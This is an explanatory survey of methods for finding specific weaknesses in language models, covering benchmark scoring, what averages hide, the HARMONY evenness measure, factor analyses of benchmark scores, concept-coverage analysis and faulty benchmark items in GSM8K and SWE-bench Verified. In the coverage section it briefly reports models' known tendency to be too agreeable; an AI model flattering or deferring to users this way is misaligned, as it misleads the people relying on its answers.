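# Finding specific weaknesses in language models: the limits of static benchmarks and the alternatives

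## What benchmarks measure and what counts as a specific weakness

A language model is a program that takes in a text, the prompt, and produces another, the response. Researchers measure and compare models using benchmarks, which are sets of test items with a fixed scoring rule. The tester runs the model on every item, scores each response with the rule (usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong), and averages the results to get the model's score. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and public leaderboards rank models by them.

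Somebody who has to repair a model, or decide whether to trust it with a particular job, needs to know which tasks it gets wrong and, if possible, why. A coding assistant might solve 80% of the test problems and still mishandle dates every time, which the overall score would not reveal. In recent years researchers have developed methods for finding such specific weaknesses. Some start from existing benchmark results, and others produce new tests for one model.

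### How a benchmark produces a score

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, split any evaluation into three choices: which items to use, how to score each response, and how to combine the item scores. Ordinary accuracy is the plainest version. The tester uses all N items, gives each response a score s of 1 or 0, and takes the mean:

accuracy = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

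Every item has the same weight, however hard it is and whatever skill it calls on.

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark that tests whether models follow instructions that a short program can check. It covers 25 types of instruction, such as writing at least a given number of words, using no commas, or answering entirely in lowercase. Each of its 541 prompts adds one or more of these instructions to an ordinary request. In one prompt, the model must say who built the first artificial ice rink in under 487 words. An answer of about a dozen words that gives John Gamgee, London and 1876 passes. The same answer with the wrong name would also pass, because the program only counts words.

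Even when a program judges the responses, researchers have to choose a scoring rule. Suppose the instruction is to end an email with a set postscript, and the model does so but puts the postscript in bold. The asterisks that mark bold text break an exact match. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a strict score and a loose one. For the loose score, the program also checks versions of the response with the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these removed. This can let an overlong answer pass a word limit once a line is removed. They calculate both scores by prompt, where the response must meet every constraint in the prompt, and by individual instruction. The same GPT-4 responses from November 2023 scored 76.9% on the strict score by prompt, the lowest of the four results, and 85.4% on the loose score by instruction, the highest.

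Newer models score close to the maximum on the test. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 95.9% for GPT-5. That leaves about 22 failed prompts for 25 types of constraint, which is very little evidence of what GPT-5 still gets wrong.

SWE-bench Verified tests programming on problems that real users reported. To build the original *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept the 2,294 that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. Some of these problems turned out to be unfair or impossible, so 93 software developers screened 1,699 of them, with three developers reviewing each one.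 OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the resulting set of 500.

One of the 500 items concerns sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A user had reported that the function kernS crashed on the input (2*x)/(x-1). The model gets this report and the whole codebase from before the repair, and has to edit the code without seeing the tests. The tester then runs two groups of tests. The first group failed because of the bug and should now pass, including a test that checks that kernS returns 2*x/(x-1). The second group passed before the edit and should still pass, which guards against a repair that breaks something else. The item counts as solved only if every test passes, and the score is the percentage of items solved.

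*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that 87% of the benchmark's items are bug fixes and that nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django. Because accuracy weights every item equally, Django accounts for nearly half the weight in any model's score.

By February 2026, the best result on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI announced there that it had stopped reporting the score because of faulty tests and because models had seen solutions in training. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which describes the research group's own runs on 484 of the items, is now labeled "Flawed". The benchmark is still one of the best illustrations of how a benchmark works because so much of its construction is public.

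### Weaknesses, failure cases and failure modes

A single wrong answer is not in itself a weakness. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls a single test on which the model's output is incorrect a failure case. In practice, an output is incorrect if a checker compares it with a reference answer and rejects it.

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *AutoDetect*, print several. In one, the instruction to Llama2-13b was to explain the importance of biodiversity without five words, among them "variety" and "species", and the response contained both. In a coding test, Mistral-7b had to write a function that imports all the functions of a Python module called os, and its code imported the module itself instead. (Python 3 does not allow the usual import-everything command inside a function, so the question was a slightly odd one to begin with.)

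A weakness is a describable kind of task on which a model fails clearly more often than its overall performance suggests. Cheng and colleagues generated questions for each of ten models, and their results include some likely examples. Claude-3-sonnet failed 29.3% of its questions about format, compared with 19.2% of its instruction-following questions overall. In coding, GLM-4-Air failed 45.6% of its questions on mathematics and algorithms, compared with 28.7% overall. GPT-3.5-turbo did slightly worse than GLM-4-Air on coding overall but failed only 30.0% of its questions on mathematics and algorithms. The weakness therefore seems specific to GLM-4-Air, though the comparison is rough because each model got its own questions.

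*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats weakness as relative and lets the user decide how low a score must be to count as one. In its tests on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on calculating combinations and arrangements and 49.1% on analysing geometry with trigonometry. A tester who sets the threshold at 60% will probably list the trigonometry as a weakness, but one who sets it at 40% will not.

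A low score may also come from tasks that are hard for every model. Jimenez and colleagues found that the success rates of different models rose and fell together across the 12 projects, so a poor result on one project may have more to do with the project than with the model. But two models with similar overall scores can still fail on different issues. When given the files that needed editing, Claude 2 solved 110 issues and SWE-Llama 13b, a model the researchers had trained themselves, solved 91. Claude 2 solved only 42% of the issues that SWE-Llama did.

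A tester who has found a weakness still does not know why the model fails. A failure mode is a recurring pattern of failure cases that share a cause. Huang and colleagues stress that a failure mode concerns how the model fails, not just what the input is about. For instance, a weakness in keeping to word limits could cover two failure modes, one where the model loses count and another where it adds a friendly closing line that pushes the answer over the limit.

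Dong and colleagues found a pattern of this sort when they varied the word limit in 48 IFEval prompts. Changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fail many test cases. The pattern recurs across prompts, but its cause is still a guess, so it is only a candidate for a failure mode.

In coding, Jimenez and colleagues tested their suspicion that the models of 2023 had trouble finding the lines that needed changing. They cut the files down to the lines that the human programmer had edited, plus 15 lines on either side. The share of issues resolved rose from 4.8% to 5.9% for Claude 2 and from 1.3% to 3.4% for GPT-4. Finding the right lines was probably part of the problem, although the shorter input may have helped by itself. But finding them can't have been the main problem, since both models still failed on more than nine issues in ten.

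Researchers do not use these words consistently. Cheng and colleagues apply "weakness" to every question that the target model (the model being tested) gets wrong. Their main metric, the identification success rate, is the share of generated tests that the target model fails, as scored by a judge model. The rate of more than 30% that they report for ChatGPT and Claude therefore reflects individual failures, not the number of distinct weaknesses.

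### Static, model-agnostic and aggregate

It is easy to run together three properties of benchmarks, partly because researchers use the word "static" for two of them.

- A benchmark is static if its makers fix the items before anyone tests a model and then leave them alone.
- It is model-agnostic if every model gets the same items, whatever its earlier answers were.
- Its result is aggregate if it comes out as one number.

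Brand and Denain call SWE-bench Verified static because nobody adds new issues to it. Hofmann and colleagues use "static" for the second property, describing static benchmarking as the practice of assuming that one set of items is best for all models.

White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) designed LiveBench so that models would not have seen the questions in training. It had about 1,000 questions in six categories, many drawn from recent mathematics competitions, scientific papers, news articles and datasets. They planned to replace about a sixth of the questions every month, so that the whole benchmark would turn over in about six months, and to keep each month's new questions private for a month. The leaderboard has kept growing, and *Position* (2026), a paper on state-of-the-art claims, gathered its results for 58 models in what are now seven categories.

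LiveBench is refreshed rather than static, but it is still model-agnostic. Epoch AI's *LiveBench* explains that each release uses a fixed set of tasks so that models can be compared fairly. White and colleagues choose which tasks to replace mainly by their age and how easy they have become, not by the mistakes of a particular model.

The results are also still aggregates, with an overall score and a score for each category. In the 2024 results, two experimental versions of Google's Gemini tied at 56.0 overall, but one scored 55.7 on reasoning and the other 45.8. The second version's developers would want to know which kinds of reasoning account for that roughly ten-point gap, and they can't learn this from having new questions every month.

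Testers can also drop either of the remaining properties on its own. Hofmann and colleagues' Fluid Benchmarking is a form of adaptive testing, in which the next item depends on the model's earlier answers, so a strong model soon gets harder items than a weak one. The items still come from a fixed pool, and the result is still a single number, an estimate of ability. Zeng and colleagues' EvalTree uses an ordinary benchmark, the same for every model, but turns the item results into a weakness profile, a list of the model's weaknesses in plain language.

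| | Items fixed in advance | Same items for every model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, SWE-bench Verified | yes | yes | an average |
| LiveBench | no, refreshed | yes | an average, plus category averages |
| Fluid Benchmarking | yes, a fixed pool | no | one ability estimate |
| EvalTree on MATH | yes | yes | a list of weaknesses |
| AutoDetect | no | no | a failure rate and the failed questions |

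### Built to rank models, not to find one model's faults

Cheng and colleagues object to benchmarks mostly because of the second property. They argue that benchmarks, whether static or dynamic, are designed to compare and rank a range of models accurately, without regard to any particular model's responses, and are therefore poor at finding one model's faults. In their own system, AutoDetect, language models write new questions based on what the target model has already got wrong. *ProEval* (2026) similarly criticizes methods that save money by testing on a small selection of items, because the selection reflects where earlier models failed and a new model may fail elsewhere.

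The claim that benchmarks are meant for ranking models is much easier to accept than the claim that they can't reveal one model's faults. Giving every model the same test is the simplest way to rank them fairly, but that test may also show where a particular model fails. Zhou and colleagues expected researchers to learn from IFEval which types of instruction models tend not to follow, and they split their own results by category. Zeng and colleagues got their finding about trigonometry from a fixed benchmark that any model can take.

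One of Cheng and colleagues' main examples is not decisive either. They observe that models scoring over 90% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, fail simple geometry questions such as computing an angle. This is a gap in GSM8K's coverage, and a fixed set of geometry questions would also have exposed these failures. But a fixed set does not let the tester follow up one odd error with ten more questions like it.

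The value of that freedom is an empirical question, and using it costs money, so a sensible tester starts with cheaper checks. The tester first considers what the overall score can show and checks whether the benchmark contains enough items of the suspected kind. If it does, the results for single items already exist, and the tester can break them down by skill and work out whether a low score on a handful of items is more than chance. The tester then makes small changes to known items, such as a different number or wording, to see whether the model's success was stable.

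If the fault is still unclear, the tester can generate new tests aimed at that model, and then search more systematically for the underlying failure modes. New tests can be wrong, so someone has to check them before blaming the model. When an agent (a model that takes many steps and uses tools) fails, it is often unclear which step was responsible, so the tester has to change the suspected cause and see whether the failure goes away. A developer who can retrain the model can also train it on the failures and test it again.

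## Reading an overall score: what averaging hides

How much a weakness lowers an overall score depends largely on how many items test it. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items involve dates, and a model answers 20% of those correctly and 95% of the rest. On average it gets 10 of the date items and 902.5 of the others right, so its score is 91.25%. Few people who saw only that score would guess that the model gets most date questions wrong.

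The loss is easy to work out for any skill:

points lost = share of items × (accuracy on the rest − accuracy on the skill)

Here that is 5% of 75 points, or 3.75 points. If only 10 of the items involved dates, the same failure would lower the score by 0.75 points, to 94.25%. A difference that small could easily be luck. The standard error of a score is the typical amount it would change with another 1,000 items of the same kind. For a model with accuracy p on N items, it is √(p(1 − p)/N), which is 0.69 points at 95%, so the 0.75-point drop is about one standard error.

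A high overall score can also hide complete failure on a skill that only a small share of the items test. A model that scores 91.25% has failed 87 or 88 items, so it could have failed every item on any skill tested by 87 items or fewer. GPT-5 failed about 22 prompts on IFEval, so it could have failed every instance of any instruction type that occurs in 22 prompts or fewer.

Models can also reach the same total in quite different ways. In this example, another 50 items test unit conversion:

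| | Dates (50 items) | Unit conversion (50 items) | Other items (900) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 95% | 95% | 91.25% |
| Model B | 95% | 20% | 95% | 91.25% |
| Model C | 91.25% | 91.25% | 91.25% | 91.25% |

The three models would tie on a leaderboard, but a company that wants a model for booking appointments should avoid Model A, and Model C has no weakness among these skills.

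A weakness can get worse while the overall score rises. If a new version of Model A improves from 95% to 97% on everything except dates but now fails every date question, its overall score still rises to 92.15%.

### A near-tie in college physics

Something similar happens with real models. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, tested several sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, on the college physics questions in MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Qwen3-4B scored 58.8% and Qwen3-8B, which is about twice its size, scored 57.8%. The percentages imply a test of 102 questions, so the two models were a single question apart. Converting the percentages for each topic into correct answers gives this:

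| Topic (questions) | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum mechanics (23) | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| Thermodynamics (9) | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Special relativity (14) | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Classical physics (21) | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Physics phenomena and applications (17) | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Electromagnetism (6) | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Solid state physics (12) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| All (102) | 60 | 59 | 71 |

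In special relativity, the two smaller models are 21 percentage points apart, a difference of only three questions. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also point out that Qwen3-4B beat the much stronger Qwen3-14B in special relativity and electromagnetism. It did so by two questions in one topic and one in the other, which is weak evidence of a real strength.

The row for physics phenomena is more convincing. Qwen3-4B got only 2 of these 17 questions right, but 58 of the other 85. Random guessing among the four options would get about four of the 17 right. The difficulty of the questions may not fully explain this result, because Gemma 3 4B, a Google model of similar size, got 7 of them right despite a lower total score (42 against 60). This topic also accounts for seven of the twelve questions by which Qwen3-14B beats Qwen3-8B. Anyone who saw only the totals would probably conclude that the largest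 model is better at physics in general.

The description "physics phenomena and applications" is vague. A clustering program formed the group and a language model named it, so a tester would have to read the 17 questions to find out what they have in common.

### HARMONY: a measure of evenness

Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose publishing a second number, HARMONY, beside the overall score. It runs from 0 to 1 and indicates how well the overall score represents the different parts of a benchmark.

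To calculate it, they first sort the items into k groups. They do this separately for each model, putting two items together if the model assigns similar probabilities to the possible next words when it answers them. Each group i has a share of the items, wᵢ, and an accuracy, aᵢ. They compare that accuracy with the model's overall accuracy, μ:

Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²)

K is 1 for a group that matches the overall accuracy exactly, and it drops toward 0 as the group's accuracy moves away in either direction. The bandwidth b controls how fast it drops. To set b, they take the median distance of the groups' accuracies from their own median and multiply it by 1.4826, with a minimum of 0.02. They then weight each K by the size of its group and rescale the results to add up to 1:

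pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / (w₁K₁ + … + wₖKₖ)

HARMONY is the entropy of these values, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread, divided by its largest possible value:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

The result is 1 if all the groups have the same p and close to 0 if one group has almost all of it.

They calculated HARMONY for 36 models from five families on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, and it differed a lot between benchmarks. Where average HARMONY was low, its values also tended to vary more from model to model (correlation −0.785). The researchers then removed items that were very similar to others, which usually raises HARMONY. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, but shifted considerably on PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research, and the shift was often statistically significant. They had removed up to half the items from the least even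 benchmarks and as little as 5% from the most even, which might explain the difference by itself, but the pattern held when they removed the same share from every benchmark.

They also followed two OLMo 2 models through training. HARMONY dipped early and then rose steadily while average accuracy changed only slightly, so a developer who watched only the average would have missed most of the change in HARMONY.

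HARMONY is less useful for someone looking for one particular weakness. Suppose the benchmark with the date questions has 20 skills with 50 items each, and the model scores 95% on nineteen skills and 20% on dates. The median distance is zero, so b takes its minimum of 0.02. K is about 0.03 for each of the nineteen skills and almost zero for dates, so each of the nineteen has p = 1/19. HARMONY is then log 19 / log 20, or 0.98, which is almost perfect.

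HARMONY can also be low when the model has no specific weakness. If a model is equally accurate on three topics, but one makes up 80% of the items and the others 10% each, HARMONY is only 0.58. Uzunoğlu and colleagues intend this, because they want the number to reflect lopsided benchmarks as well as lopsided models, but it means a low value needs further investigation.

HARMONY also doesn't measure how large the differences between topic scores are. Qwen3-4B's reported values are nearly the same for college physics (0.765), where its topic scores range from 11.8% to 100%, and college biology (0.757), where they range from 71.7% to 88.5%. This is probably because b grows when a model's topic scores are widely spread, which makes the measure more tolerant of differences.

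The values also depend on how items are grouped. When the researchers grouped items by the meaning of their text instead, the new values correlated at 0.90 with the old ones but differed by 0.11 on average. That is much larger than some of the differences they interpret. On IFEval, for example, they treat a drop from 0.818 for Qwen3-4B to 0.799 for Qwen3-8B as a sign that the larger model's results are less even. They recommend reporting HARMONY alongside results by topic, not in place of them, which seems right.

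### Most benchmarks rank models alike

If models differed mainly in their particular strengths and weaknesses, a model near the top of one benchmark would often be near the bottom of another. In practice this is fairly rare. Researchers have measured the agreement with factor analysis, a method that psychologists developed for human ability tests. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale every column to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then they look for a hidden quantity, one number per model, that accounts for as much of the table as possible:

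zᵢⱼ = λⱼθᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the rescaled score of model i on benchmark j, and θᵢ is the model's value on the hidden quantity, or factor. The loading λⱼ is how strongly the benchmark is connected to the factor, and eᵢⱼ is the part of the score that the factor doesn't explain. The factor explains a share λⱼ² of the differences between models on benchmark j.

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) looked for common factors in the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks, using data from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. One factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. To decide how many factors to keep, they compared the data with random tables of the same size, which supported keeping only one.

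Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used principal component analysis, a closely related method, and found that one component explained 90% of the variance across 19 models and five benchmarks, compared with the usual 40–60% in human ability tests. Some of the agreement comes from progress over time, since recent models beat old ones at nearly everything. After Krakauer subtracted the trend over release dates, one component still explained 77%. Five benchmarks produce a figure like that if each pair correlates at about 0.71.

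Krakauer also suggests that the general factor has weakened since models began to specialize in long reasoning. In the newest period, from September 2024, the first component explains only 64% of the variance on four benchmarks. But this figure comes from four models, which Krakauer accepts are too few to confirm a second factor.

These results imply that many benchmarks rank models in much the same order, but for three reasons they do not rule out particular weaknesses in a given model.

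- The unexplained part is bigger than it sounds. If a factor explains 75% of the variance, a typical model's score still differs from the predicted one by half a standard deviation, because √0.25 = 0.5. On a benchmark where the standard deviation between models is 15 points, that is 7.5 points. Even at 90% it is nearly 5 points.
- The analysis starts from benchmark averages. Models A, B and C in the example above all enter the table as 91.25%, so no later calculation can separate them.
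- Rescaling removes anything that all models share. If every model failed every date question, there would be no differences between models for a factor to explain.

In one of Haznitrama and colleagues' tests, a model has to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes it has already ruled out, and gets a score from 0 to 1. In one setting, GPT-5 scored 0.631 when it saw the boxes only as an image and 0.989 when the image came with a text description, which contained no new information about the boxes. The format made no significant difference for a small group of human participants. GPT-5 was among the strongest models of its time overall, but on this task it had a specific weakness in working from images.

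In another of their tests, models choose the missing piece of a visual pattern. Scores were almost unrelated to the models' averages on 11 standard benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.09. They tested only ten models, so a moderate relationship is still possible, but a high average did not guarantee a high score on the puzzles.

### Studies that find more than one factor

Krakauer removed the first component and found that the benchmarks still formed two groups. In one, MATH and GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions) correlated at 0.59. In the other, GSM8K and HumanEval (a set of short programming problems) correlated at 0.53. Correlations between the groups were mostly negative, which Krakauer takes as a sign of specialization.

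The negative correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The five benchmarks have almost equal loadings on the first component, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average. Each model's five remainders therefore add up to roughly zero, so a model above its average on one benchmark must be below it on others. This alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. The two positive correlations are harder to dismiss, though they come from only 19 models.

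In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors, which they call skills. These include general language understanding, reading long documents, answering specialist questions, and graduate-level reasoning. When they left out 30% of the models at random, all eight factors reappeared with little change.

However, they found eight factors partly because they required the factors to explain 85% of the variance in total. The single factor that Haznitrama and colleagues found explains 75%, so it would not have met that standard either. Some of the eight factors are also weak. The task most closely tied to the social and ethical factor has a loading of 0.38, so the factor explains about 14% of the variance in scores on that task.

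A skill profile could show differences that an overall rating hides. Two of the models had similar ratings on Chatbot Arena, 1322 and 1316, but very different profiles on the eight skills. Chatbot Arena is a site where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and kept five factors. Scores on two tasks that involve looking up attributes in a list, one about a table of penguins and one about colored objects, correlated at 0.93, while scores on understanding sports and on a puzzle called "web of lies" correlated at only 0.11.

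In an ordinary analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the five factors explained together. Kearns suspected that this factor mostly reflected the models' size. The thesis therefore proposes a statistical model in which size directly influences the factors. It also applies a logistic transformation to the scores, which stretches the scale near its ends, so that an improvement from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%. With both changes, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

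The transformation seems to have caused most of the change. Without the size term, the three figures were 41%, 37% and 14%. The new factors were also still related to size, one of them more closely than the original dominant factor had been. So the thesis gives good evidence that a dominant factor can depend on the scale of the scores, but weaker evidence that the factor was really model size.

The number of factors evidently depends on the tasks and models in the table, and on how the researcher treats the scores. Ten popular benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and coding allow fewer separate factors than 44 tasks that include summarization and social bias. Someone looking for one model's faults does not need to settle the number, because even an eight-factor solution describes patterns shared by many models, and one model's trouble with dates would hardly affect it.

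### What an average is good for

In *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, Federiakin (2025) criticizes simple averages for weighting every item equally, although some are better than others at separating strong models from weak ones. But Federiakin notes in their favor that benchmarks tend to be so long that the measurement error becomes very small. The statistical alternatives also need results from many models, which a developer tuning one model for a special task may not have.

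Results for single skills are much less stable than the overall score because they rest on fewer items. In the example at the start of this section, the standard error of the overall score is under one point. For accuracy on the 50 date items it is 5.7 points, and with only 10 items it would be 12.6 points.

Averages are also a good general guide to which models people prefer. For 13 models with Chatbot Arena ratings, Maimon and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.86 between the ratings and a plain average of task scores. The correlation was 0.73 for the average of their eight skill scores and about 0.97 for a single task that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. These figures are rough because they come from only 13 models, but they are no evidence that a more elaborate summary ranks models better.

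Because benchmarks overlap so much, a small set of tasks can be enough to rank models. Maimon and colleagues ran 20 models on 12 of their 44 tasks and estimated the remaining scores from the factors. The estimates were markedly poor for only one model. But each estimate is the score that would be normal for a model with those 12 results, so the method would miss an unusual failure on one of the other 32 tasks.

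## Checking whether a benchmark tests the suspected weakness

An existing benchmark can confirm a suspicion that a model mishandles dates only if some of its items involve dates, those items are sound, and the model has not already seen the answers. Popular benchmarks often fail to meet at least one of these conditions, and the score does not show when this happens.

### Coverage

If the suspected weakness is with dates, a text search of the benchmark's items may be enough. Items where the model should ask for more information are harder to search for because they have no keyword in common. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) looks for concepts like this in the model's internal activity.

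A language model turns each token it reads (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite that list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Ideally each entry responds to one recognizable topic or pattern, and an automatic procedure labels it in words. Bohacek and colleagues call these entries concepts. The dictionary they used for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has more than 45,000 concepts.

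Their method, Competency Gaps, has four steps:

1. Run each item through the model and the autoencoder, and average each concept's activation over the tokens. The result, s(c, i), is how strongly concept c is present in item i.
2. Add up these values over the whole benchmark, and divide by the average total for all concepts. A coverage of 1 means that the concept is as present as the average one.

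   coverage(c) = Σᵢ s(c, i) / average over all concepts c′ of Σᵢ s(c′, i)

3. Average the model's item scores m(i), giving more weight to items where the concept is more active.

   performance(c) = Σᵢ m(i) s(c, i) / Σᵢ s(c, i)

4. Average both results over several benchmarks, with equal weight for each benchmark.

If a concept has an activation of 0.8 in an item the model gets wrong, 0.2 in one it gets right, and zero everywhere else, the model's performance on that concept is 0.2.

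Bohacek and colleagues applied this to Llama on ten benchmarks of factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning, and social bias. A few concepts dominated, including one for discussions of English Premier League football. Another 314 concepts, about 1% of the dictionary, were missing from all ten, including "The assistant explaining why it needs more information" and "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements".

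Nine of the ten benchmarks missed at least 30% of the concepts. Most of these gaps are harmless because a benchmark doesn't need to cover unrelated concepts, such as cookery in a mathematics test. A judge model rated between 4.9% and 34.5% of the concepts as relevant, depending on the benchmark. But some of the missing concepts seemed relevant. Social IQA, a test of social reasoning, lacked "Instructions about how someone should behave or what qualities to embody". In a separate analysis of SWE-bench with another model, compilation and computer security were among the least covered concepts, and none of the benchmark's 12 projects is a compiler or a security tool.

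A high coverage value or a low performance value for a concept does not mean that the benchmark tests it. A word problem about a football match may activate the football concept, but the score depends on the arithmetic. The concepts on which Llama performed worst included politely rejecting inappropriate requests and keeping professional boundaries, which Bohacek and colleagues connect with the known tendency of models to be too agreeable. But most of the ten benchmarks score something else, such as the answer to a mathematics problem, and similar concepts were also among the least covered. The researchers warn that a concept can have a low performance value just because it is active in the hardest items.

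The method is also limited to the concepts in the dictionary. If the model has no internal representation of some legal procedure, the analysis can't reveal that the benchmark lacks items about it, even though this may be where the model is weakest. The autoencoder of a different model, Gemma 2 2B, produced similar themes but a different list of concepts. The values were stable over 100 runs that each left out a random 20% of the items, with a standard deviation of 0.014 for performance and 0.025 for coverage. Given its limits, the method seems most useful for suggesting gaps that a person can check by reading the items.

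### Whether the items measure what they claim to

A benchmark can have many items on a subject and still measure something else. Construct validity is how well a test's score serves as evidence of what the test is supposed to measure. GSM8K's word problems, for example, are supposed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, but they are scored by exact match with the reference answer, so a model that reasons correctly may get no credit if it writes its answer in an unexpected form.

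Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well researchers deal with this problem. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, dating from 2018 to 2024, and searched the titles and abstracts for benchmarks of language models. This left 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened these down to 522, and 29 experts then selected 445 and answered a set of questions about each one. Among the results were these:

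- 78.2% of the articles defined what they wanted to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is an example.
- 61.2% treated the thing they measured as a combination of several abilities.
- 12.3% took their items only from datasets that were easy to obtain, and another 27.0% did so in part.
- 81.3% used exact matching for at least some of the scoring.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
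- 53.4% presented evidence that their benchmark was valid.

These percentages are approximate because many questions called for judgment. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the articles, agreement was 0.524, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

A benchmark that takes its questions from a convenient source can miss a weakness. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model could do well on them and still make mistakes with larger numbers.

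Scoring rules can also make a model appear to have a weakness it doesn't have. Of the benchmarks, 21.1% require a particular output format, such as JSON. A model that gets the answers right but makes mistakes in JSON will appear to have gotten them wrong. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the format separately and letting the model try again, which would show whether the problem is the formatting or the answers.

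### Finding faulty items from the pattern of answers

Some items are simply wrong. Reading thousands of them is expensive, so Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use the results of many models to decide which to read first. They assume that a benchmark measures one ability, and that the probability of model i answering item j correctly is

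P(correct) = σ(θᵢ − zⱼ)

where θᵢ is the model's ability, zⱼ is the item's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. If this is right, stronger models should have a better chance on every item. The results on any one item should therefore correlate positively with the results on other items and with the total score. Items with the lowest correlations go to an expert for review.

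One such item, from the safety benchmark AIR-Bench, asks in heavy slang for a graphic novel character who is a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur". "Bird" here means a woman, and the item is supposed to test whether the model will produce a negative stereotype. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds did better.

Experts examined the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where they confirmed the most flaws, 42 of the 50 items (84%) had a real flaw. Some medical questions referred to a missing picture, and text recognition had turned a seven into a three in a Thai exam.

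About 30 of the first 100 questions in GSM8K were faulty, nearly all because of the automatic grader. On a question about the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars, for example, the grader accepted $7 but rejected $7.00. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, had the third-lowest score before a revision of the benchmark and the second-highest after it. Anyone who trusted the original result might have tried to fix a weakness in school arithmetic that the model didn't have.

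Truong and colleagues recommend applying the method to results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organizations, which few private benchmarks have. A more serious problem for someone looking for weaknesses is that the method assumes all items measure a single ability. A good item may test an unusual skill that otherwise strong models lack, and it would look suspicious for the same reason as a faulty one. Truong and colleagues show mathematically that negative correlations can arise when items depend on different abilities. Deleting suspicious items without reading them could therefore remove the best evidence of a weakness.

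### SWE-bench Verified: tests that reject correct code

The developers who screened SWE-bench Verified in 2024 were looking for unfair problems, but they missed many. Before giving up the benchmark in February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems:

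| Fault | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on details that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check extra functions that the description doesn't ask for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

In one problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, a user asks for diagrams to include type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The original fix added a function called get_annotation, which the tests import by name, but that name doesn't appear in the problem description. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails as soon as the tests load.

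Another problem concerns a sympy function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The original code change fixed three issues, but the description given to the model covers only one. Models often fixed that issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. A tester who collected these failures might well conclude that the models are weak at type hints or modular arithmetic.

The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the benchmark, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate. If all 82 were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best result at the time. Some can still be solved, because a model may guess or remember the right name. Still, faulty problems probably caused a large share of top models' failures in early 2026.

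### Tests that accept incomplete code

Tests that are too lenient have the opposite effect and hide a model's weaknesses. OpenAI's audit was unlikely to find such tests because it covered only problems that o3 often failed.

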